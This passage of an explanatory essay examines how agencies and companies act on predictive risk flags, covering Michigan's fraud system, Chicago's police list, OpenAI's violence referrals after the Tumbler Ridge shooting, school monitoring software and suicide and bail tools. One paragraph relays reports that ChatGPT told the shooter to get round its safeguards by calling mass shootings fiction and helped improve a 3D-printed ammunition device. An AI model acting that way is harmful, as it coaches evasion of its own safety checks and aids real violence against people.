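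The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each victim €30,000. Officials had finished nearly all the individual assessments by the start of 2026, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), the government's progress report for the first half of that year. Many parents are now claiming further damages, and four in five choose to do so through the foundation SGH. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that SGH settles about 300 claims a month but would need to settle at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October 2026, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026) reported that the government would probably miss this target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

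Money can't repair all of the harm, because the authorities took some of these families' children into care. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter, describes a series of state interventions in the families' lives that began with the wrongful repayment demands. Parents had been promised a new assessment of every removal, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this will not happen for now.

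### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment benefit system, MiDAS, applied detection rules to existing records to find fraud that had supposedly already happened, rather than to forecast anyone's behaviour. The case shows how much harm an agency can do after a flag, even when there is a definite answer to whether someone committed fraud.

A typical indicator was a conflict between a person's claim and the wages an employer had reported. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly, so someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March could seem to have been paid while unemployed. The computer raised the flag and, in most cases, also made the finding of fraud, which carried a financial penalty.

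Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in a first review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 out of 22,427. But that review covered fewer than half of the cases the system had flagged. The full results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

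| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share that the agency later reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Share that it upheld | 15% | 56% | 30% |

These figures provide a rare measure of human review as a second test. The odds that a finding was correct were 15 to 85 when the computer acted alone and 56 to 44 when an investigator also reviewed the case. The review therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 7, provided that the cases investigators received were similar to the others. It was a safeguard, but 44% of the findings that passed it were still wrong.

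Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. The system had often identified a real overpayment and then treated it as fraud, even though a discrepancy in the records can't prove intent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through the review, 5% of the reversed cases involved no overpayment.

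To prevent this, the agency needed rules that distinguished a mistake from a lie, and a person to apply them before it imposed a penalty. Better prediction would not have helped. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said that running the system without human review for so long had broken federal law.

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state was refunding $20.8 million in August 2017 and had dropped criminal charges the month before. Many people were owed no refund because Michigan's unemployment agency had never collected their penalties. The agency said in December 2023 that it would replace the system, in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*.

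### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago police began a pilot that ranked people by their predicted risk of being murdered. The first version used only two indicators, both based on the people someone had been arrested with: how many of them had later been murdered, and how many murder victims had been arrested with one of them. Staff at headquarters reviewed the ranking, made some changes using their own intelligence, and put 426 people on a list.

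*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Over the next year, 405 people were murdered in Chicago. Three of them were among the 426 people on the list, so 99.3% of its flags were wrong.

The list predicted this rare event quite well. About 320 of the victims had criminal records, among some 870,000 people with an arrest history, a rate of about one in 2,700. The list's likelihood ratio among these people was about 19, although this figure is very rough because it is based on three deaths. The list was about as strong as the imaginary tool with a ratio of 20 and, like that tool, needed a careful second test.

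Saunders and colleagues found that district police commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the list of flagged people. In more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders told their officers to make contact with the people on it. Those people were 50% more likely than similar people who weren't listed to have a recorded police contact, but no less likely to be shot or murdered. The murder rate was already falling before the pilot, and the list had no measurable effect on it.

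The people on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is shaky because only nine of them were arrested, but the police gave the researchers a plausible explanation. After a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, even though it was meant to forecast who might be killed. The extra arrests may have solved real crimes, but they also make the list hard to test. Its developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure counts arrests, some of the apparent success may come from officers checking the list.

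Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but not people with a gunshot wound and no arrests. The data included people who had apparently committed crimes after they died. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019.

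All officers could look up the scores, and some misunderstood them badly. A district commander thought about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. In police records, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. For these officers, having any score was itself a flag, although a score showed only that the police had arrested the person at least once.

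Chicago police used the scores to help choose people for visits meant to offer support and warn them about violence. Under the department's rules, a person who had been visited could face harsher charges if later arrested. A high score could also help qualify a person for a programme of tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where other agencies could read them. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose targets for arrest operations, and that the list included people never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

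The police chose to use the scores in these ways, without a strict law like the one in the Netherlands that turned flags into punishments. They also didn't monitor what officers or other agencies did with the scores. The prediction itself contributed too, because it counted everyone who was arrested as guilty.

No one can say how many people suffered because of a score, since the department did not monitor how its staff used the scores. The police shut the programme down in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended deleting the scores and ensuring that other agencies could no longer see them. It did not recommend telling or compensating the people affected.

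### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant committed a crime, and the defendant can win without saying anything. A flag can reverse this burden if the agency acts unless the flagged person objects. The person then has to prove their innocence, and any delay or missing document counts against them.

In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total. The other 93% stood because nobody appealed, and the agency later found that 70% of those were wrong, so not appealing was very weak evidence of guilt. Many people may not have known that they needed to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. When people did appeal,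 judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings.

To respond, a flagged person also needs to know why she was flagged. In the Netherlands, parents whom the computer flagged had to send documents to an official who didn't know why it had picked them. Even the data protection authority struggled to find out. In July 2017, the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in choosing whom to check. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that this answer had not been fully accurate.

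Still, a Michigan claimant who got a hearing could settle the matter with a payslip showing which weeks she had worked. No document can show what a person will do in the future. A man whom the police expect to commit a violent crime can point out that he hasn't committed one, but the prediction could still come true.

Good behaviour after a flag is evidence that a person is harmless, but it builds up slowly. Suppose that 29% of the people with a certain flag would eventually commit the offence, and that each of them has a one in five chance of doing so in any given year. After a year, all of the harmless people have a clean record, and so do 80% of the others. A clean year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a flagged person's risk from 29% to 25%. The risk is still 14% after four clean years, and takes nine to fall below 6%.

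He could instead challenge the indicators. But a correct record can still produce a misleading score, and he might have to show that he differs from other people with the same record in some way the tool missed. In Chicago, even an acquittal didn't help, because the score still counted the arrest. The inspector general's office said separating arrests from convictions would have lowered some people's scores or removed them altogether.

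Supporters of risk flags can fairly reply that a flag is not an accusation, and that it places no burden on the person flagged if it leads only to a check that the agency carries out itself. This is true when an official discards an air passenger's match before the passenger lands. It was also largely true in Douglas County, where a family with a score of 19 didn't have to prove anything, because caseworkers needed a reason other than the score to investigate.

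A prediction is hardest to disprove when the agency has already acted on it. Laudan and Allen's bail proposal, for example, would keep some defendants in jail unless they could show that they were not dangerous. The most direct evidence would be a period of freedom in which they harmed nobody, which they can't provide while in jail.

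## Scanning chatbot conversations and pupils' messages for signs of violence

Companies and schools also flag people for what they write. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is planning violence, and reports some users to the police. Thousands of American school districts use software that searches pupils' messages and documents for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Words can be a stronger indicator than an old arrest, because some people write down what they plan to do. But many more people write about violence in stories, jokes, history essays and moments of anger, and these systems scan that writing too.

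### From a message to a police referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software first analyses what users write and how they behave. This software includes reasoning models, blocklists, classifiers that sort text into categories, and tools that match files against known illegal ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that people can also report content.

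Trained staff then look at each flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Staff investigate further in a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and rate the risk against a set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

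OpenAI can decide whether to ban a user mostly by checking whether the text broke its rules, but deciding whether to make a referral requires predicting whether the user will attack someone. A reviewer can be certain that a user asked for help with a shooting and still have little idea whether he would carry one out.

Users can appeal against a ban, but neither of OpenAI's documents mentions a way to contest a police referral or commits the company to telling the user about one. The documents also don't say how many reviewers there are. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

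In October 2026, OpenAI announced milder responses that need no reviewer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Such responses can have a lower threshold than a referral because their mistakes do less harm. If the software misjudges a novelist, the novelist loses a conversation but doesn't get a visit from the police.

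OpenAI also predicts which users are under 18 and gives them a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing they write suggests violence. Adults whom the software misclassifies as teenagers have to prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI has not published how often this happens.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

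In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered telling the police. They decided not to because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

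Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and the company's system for detecting returning banned users missed it. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

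Canadian ministers met the company two weeks after the killings, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later, on 26 February. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

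O'Leary says OpenAI loosened its criteria "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a method and a time to refer someone. If the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before February, but O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. She also says the company's current view has "the benefit of our continued learnings", so staff using the new criteria last winter might still have decided against a referral.

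The warning signs in this account are easier to see now than they were in June 2025, when a reviewer had to compare it with every other account that looked similar. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI banned 2,000 equally worrying users that year and only one of them went on to kill. The chance to save eight lives might justify having a police officer talk to each of the 2,000, but holding them all in custody for weeks would be much harder to defend. The real number of similar accounts is not public.

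We also don't know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. That depends on what the police would have found and what they could have done about it seven or eight months before the attack.

When OpenAI banned the account, Canada's federal privacy act for businesses, PIPEDA, allowed companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but did not require them to. O'Leary attributed the decision to OpenAI's own threshold, and her promises to the minister were voluntary.

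In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI published an account of its safety procedures. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for leaving Tumbler Ridge out of it.

Staff and students from the school filed 30 lawsuits against OpenAI in September, when seven from victims' families were already before a federal court in California (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued OpenAI too.

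The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent because it did not report Van Rootselaar's chats. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

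The lawsuits are also about what ChatGPT wrote to her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) relays reports by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional, and later told her how to improve an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs to be released on 8 December, but withheld the parts about weapons and explosives. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by improving ChatGPT's responses, without predicting what any user would do.

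### An invented example with a billion users

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack. The company's software flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 planners and 999,999 harmless people, so about one in 1,000 flagged users is planning an attack.

This software is far better than any real tool for predicting violence described so far. Its likelihood ratio is 990, compared with 4.3 for the COMPAS violence label. With the accuracy of the pooled suicide algorithms, which had a sensitivity of 45% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag 450 planners and 50 million harmless people.

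The base rate is a guess, but even if ten times as many users were planning attacks, 99% of the flags would still be wrong.

The company would then need people to review the flags. The table shows how the results for the 990 correct flags and 999,999 wrong ones depend on how well reviewers can tell them apart.

| Right flags that reviewers confirm | Wrong flags that reviewers confirm | Planners referred to police | Harmless people referred | PPV of a referral |
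|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 10% | 693 | 100,000 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1% | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 891 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 891 | 100 | 90% |

The reviewers in the second row have a likelihood ratio of 7, about the same as Michigan's fraud investigators, and more than 99% of the reviewers' referrals would be wrong. For most referrals to be right, reviewers who confirm 90% of the planners could wrongly refer only about one in 1,100 of the harmless people they read about, even though these people's messages already looked dangerous enough for very good software to flag them.

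A reviewer may manage this in easy cases, such as a student's essay on a historical massacre. It is much harder when a man has written several angry messages about a former employer, because the reviewer is mostly working from the same text that the software scanned. She usually can't find out whether he owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, although the police often can.

Some users state what they mean to do, which makes a reviewer's task easier. Stated intentions were also very informative in the Dutch study of births, and some people planning a crime apparently tell a chatbot what they would hide from an official. A detailed plan with a name, a date and a weapon might well have a likelihood ratio in the thousands. But a rule that flags only such plans will miss people who say less.

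The reviewers' workload also depends on how often the company checks conversations. If reviewers spent 12 minutes on each flag, as the Colorado caseworkers did on each report, a million flags would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. A large company could afford that. But if every user had one conversation a day and the false positive rate applied to each conversation, the company would get a million false flags a day. Reviewing them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The company would have to raise the threshold or use more software to do most of the reviewing.

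Checking messages one at a time can miss a plan that emerges gradually. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise harmful intent within and across conversations. The extra context could clear someone whose violent message was part of a novel, but it also gives the software more chances to find something alarming in a daily user's history.

### What OpenAI has published about its results

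OpenAI reported users to the police more than 200 times from July to September 2026, according to a company post on 30 October. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

If OpenAI had a billion users, 200 referrals would be one for every five million users. As with police cameras, we can learn almost nothing from such a small share about how many flags are right. If 1,000 users were planning attacks, as in the invented example, the company would also miss at least 800 of them with only 200 referrals.

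OpenAI supported its claim with links to news reports on two cases, one of which was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. A single stalking case doesn't show how well the system can identify people who are planning a killing.

The other case was in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, and Rijo describes it from a news site's summary of a BBC report. The authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and went home on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

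His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious omission, because the replies might show that the two months of messages were part of a story or that ChatGPT had steered the conversation towards violence. They might also make him look worse. The reports about Tumbler Ridge suggest that investigators shouldn't simply accept a claim that a plan was fictional, but they need both sides of the conversation to judge that claim properly.

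The referral may have saved a child's life, or the farmer may have lost 54 days of freedom over something he wrote but didn't mean. As with a detained defendant, his arrest makes it harder to find out which is true.

OpenAI didn't provide the information needed to judge the figure of 200. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no count of chats ended or accounts banned. Rijo adds that it didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI also hasn't published how many flags its staff reviewed, how many they dismissed, or how often a referral was mistaken.

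OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. It also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. The page has no count of referrals for violence.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not said which data. A count of referrals and a few successful examples would not be enough to estimate the PPV. OpenAI would also need to learn from the police what happened after each referral, and even then some cases would remain uncertain.

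Missed cases are harder to count, but outsiders can test for some of them. OpenAI says it may notify parents when its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts. The test doesn't measure how well OpenAI detects planned violence, and reviewers might treat a new test account differently from a real teenager's. But a system with few false alarms may have a threshold so high that it misses people who state the danger openly.

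### Software that monitors pupils

Schools have more experience with this kind of scanning. Gaggle, one of the largest American suppliers of the software, checks what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible danger. Suppliers rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the Associated Press used a public records request to get figures from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Its 2025 investigation found that Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them harmless, and over 200 of those came from homework.

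About a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention. That is a far higher PPV than in the chatbot example, mainly because Gaggle looks for much more common problems, including self-harm, bullying and drug use. If the district had counted an alert as correct only when the pupil was planning an attack, nearly all the alerts would probably have been wrong.

The mistakes in Lawrence were often easy to correct. Gaggle flagged photography students for nudity, and they proved there was none by showing staff copies of the pictures. Another student said the software flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". Officials later changed the settings to reduce such alerts, but by then students had already had to explain innocent work to school staff.

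An alert in Tennessee had much worse consequences. In 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her mother told the Associated Press that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl, who spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

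The software had correctly found a sentence about killing people. The adults could see the rest of the conversation, which showed how the joke arose, and they could have discussed it with her. Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment".

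Supporters say the software saves lives, and officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody can know how many of those pupils would have died without an alert. The claim is plausible for suicide, though, because suicidal thoughts are much more common among teenagers than plans for a shooting, and a pupil may write about them before telling an adult. If an alert leads to a private talk with a counsellor, a school can reasonably accept two false alarms for each useful alert.

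In Polk County, Florida, a district with over 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. According to the Associated Press, these led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of the examinations may have prevented a death. But lawyers who work with these children say many remember the experience as traumatic, so sending a child for a hospital examination needs much stronger evidence than having a counsellor ask them a question.

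The two districts' alert counts are also hard to compare. Lawrence is much smaller than Polk County, yet it recorded more than twice as many alerts in less than a quarter of the time. Polk's figure may include only the alerts that reached its safety officers. To interpret a district's count, readers need to know which alerts it includes and what staff did about them.

### Whether companies should have to report more users

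The case for wider reporting is strongest for people whom a company has already investigated. OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar, and its staff read her messages and thought them serious enough for a ban. People who have reached that stage are much more likely to be dangerous than the average user, although nobody outside the company knows how much more likely.

A ban also does little to protect the public. At most, it stops someone from using one product to plan an attack. It does not change their intentions or remove their weapons. Only the police can check whether they have a gun or speak to the people around them. The families and the government of British Columbia find it hard to accept that a company could consider someone too dangerous for its chatbot and tell nobody who might have intervened.

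One precedent in American law is the rule that online services must report the child sexual abuse material they find. This explains why OpenAI makes so many reports. But a prohibited image is already an offence, and software can often match it with a known file, whereas a reviewer reading an angry conversation has to judge what the writer will do next.

Therapists are a closer comparison. In 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, California's highest court held that a therapist who believes a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many states later passed laws about this duty. A chatbot company could have a similar duty once its staff have read a conversation and recognised the danger. But the staff know far less about the person than a therapist would, and they choose whom to read about from a vastly larger group.

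The therapists' duty may also have increased the violence the court meant to prevent. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn possible victims increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states that passed such laws could have differed from the others in ways he didn't capture, but it is still a good reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

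Privacy scholars worry about a similar effect on everyone who uses these services. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Most of those readers presumably had no connection with terrorism. Someone who wants to stop having violent thoughts might likewise avoid mentioning them to a chatbot, or to any service that could call the police. A determined attacker could switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

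Supporters of reporting can answer that a conversation with a chatbot isn't therapy. If ChatGPT did help Van Rootselaar with her weapons, the town would have been safer if fear of the police had kept her from using it. This argument is convincing when applied to people who want practical help with an attack, but less so when applied to the much larger number who are frightened, angry or unwell, and whom a chatbot might persuade to see a doctor.

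The lawsuits may change the companies' behaviour even if no legislature acts. A company that fails to report a future killer can face dozens of claims and have to apologise publicly. A harmless person who never learns why the police came is much less likely to sue. The safest response for the company is therefore to refer more people and leave the police to assess them, much as a magistrate who fears blame may detain people who pose little risk. In the invented example, letting 1% of wrong flags through review instead of 0.1% would refer 9,000 more harmless people to the police without finding any more planners.

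A legal duty to report would therefore have to define the danger precisely, and Tumbler Ridge shows how difficult that is. A duty limited to credible and imminent plans would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI's staff looked for such a plan in June 2025 and didn't find one. If the duty were broad enough to cover what they did find, it would also cover other users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Only OpenAI has the records to estimate how many such users there are.

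## What reduces the errors or the harm they do

An agency that can't make its flags much more accurate can still respond to them more gently, wait for better evidence before it acts, or measure its mistakes. It can also ask whether it needs to predict anything about individuals at all.

### Calling veterans at risk of suicide

A wrong flag does little damage if it leads to an offer of help. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, has used flags this way since 2017 through its REACH VET programme. Every month, a model scores all its patients, and each local facility flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes their names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment, get in touch and offer extra care, such as a safety plan for what the patient will do in a suicidal crisis.

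Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the model to patient records from five months of 2018. These are the monthly averages, with likelihood ratios calculated from their counts.

| Outcome within 30 days | All 6.3 million patients | The 6,276 flagged patients | PPV | Share of cases the flag missed | Likelihood ratio |
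|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98% | 19 |
| Suicide or attempted suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85% | 150 |

A likelihood ratio of 19 is much higher than the violence tools achieve, yet the programme flags about 1,850 patients for each one who dies within the month. Even a perfect model would have a PPV for suicide of at most about 3%, because the programme flags 35 times as many patients as die in a month. The case for the programme therefore depends on whether a call helps the people flagged, including the great majority who would have survived without one.

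Many flagged patients would improve without the programme, because patients tend to be flagged at their worst moment, often after a suicide attempt. Their improvement therefore doesn't show clinicians whether the programme works. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by comparing four groups: flagged patients and patients just below the cut-off, both after the programme began and in 2014–15, when the model would have flagged people but nobody was calling them.

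The share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after they qualified than in the six months before. The equivalent fall in 2014–15 was 7 points. Among patients just below the cut-off, the share fell by 4 points, compared with 3 points in 2014–15. The programme's apparent effect is the extra fall among flagged patients minus the extra fall among the others, (10 − 7) − (4 − 3), or 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, which is odd because the groups differed little in either. The smaller figure may be more accurate. Flagged patients also made fewer emergency visits, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

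No evidence so far shows that the REACH VET programme prevents deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and found no significant difference in suicides. They estimated an 8% reduction over two years, but the data were consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, and they had 266,246 observations.

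The programme also reaches very few of the patients who die by suicide. Preventing every death among flagged patients within the month would have reduced suicides among the health service's patients by only 2%. A lower threshold would reach more of the people who die, but flagging the top 5% would mean calling about 314,000 patients a month. The number of clinicians, rather than the harm done by false alarms, would then limit how many patients a health service could flag.

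Offers of help are harmless only if they don't lead to punishment or coercion. Chicago's police visited people on their list partly to offer support, but a person they had visited could face harsher charges later. If a hospital used a flag with the same 0.05% PPV to admit patients against their will, it would confine about 1,850 people for each death it might prevent.

### Scores as advice to child protection workers

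A score can also help officials without being used as a flag. The best evidence comes from Grimon and Mills's trial, *Better Together?*, in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children by household, letting teams see a risk score for some families but not others.

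The tool resembled the one in Douglas County, also in Colorado. It scored the family's history from 1 to 20. Workers assessed the new report themselves and were free to ignore the score. The child's chance of entering foster care within two years was less than 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, because child protection records depend partly on whom the agency chooses to investigate. They combined six kinds of visit, such as visits for injuries and drug exposure, into one index. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046), and injury admissions were 21% lower (p = 0.068). About 0.6% of these children were in the worst 1% of the whole sample for harm, compared with 1.5% of children whose scores the teams could not see.

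These results are encouraging, but they only just pass the usual statistical test. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the index that combines them or the comparison of the worst 1%. None of the six differences was significant at the 5% level by itself. The trial found no clear effect on later reports of maltreatment or on removals from home.

The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw a score, and seeing one did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. But when they saw a score, they investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Based on the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that workers who saw a score did not have to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. They also estimate that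 investigating every child above a set score would have produced worse results than leaving the decision to the workers.

Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with it investigated both at similar rates. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

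In Baron and colleagues' trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, supervisors did more for the highest-scoring children, and later maltreatment fell. Both trials found that scores can help trained staff who have other evidence, but their findings differ on how, so an agency couldn't be sure which part of either system to copy.

### Simulated and actual gains in bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 simulation is the best-known estimate of what prediction could do for courts. In the simulation, replacing judges with a model in bail decisions reduced the number of people jailed by about 40% without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could instead have cut crime by up to 24.7%.

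To run the simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

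Much of the gain came from correcting inconsistent decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and stricter judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk instead of focusing on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and jail low-risk people facing serious ones.

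"Crime" in this study mostly means missing a court date, which is far more common than violence, so a model can find groups with a 75% risk. The results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that flags for rare violence are mostly wrong, and they can't justify detaining people as dangerous. Courts can also address missed hearings with gentler options than jail, such as reminders and help with transport.

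Courts that adopted scores have seen much less change than the simulation suggests. A review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the only randomised trial, judges' error rates were the same with and without the score. Grimon and Mills point out that the 2023 analysis of that trial covered only one judge, so it's weak evidence about judges in general.

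The difference arises partly because simulations assume judges always follow the model, while real judges often overrule it, and partly because courts mostly use simpler tools than the one Kleinberg and colleagues built. When researchers compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with judges' own decisions, the tool had a higher false positive rate, and its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. Making judges follow it more closely could therefore have made their decisions worse.

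### Starting from a reported threat

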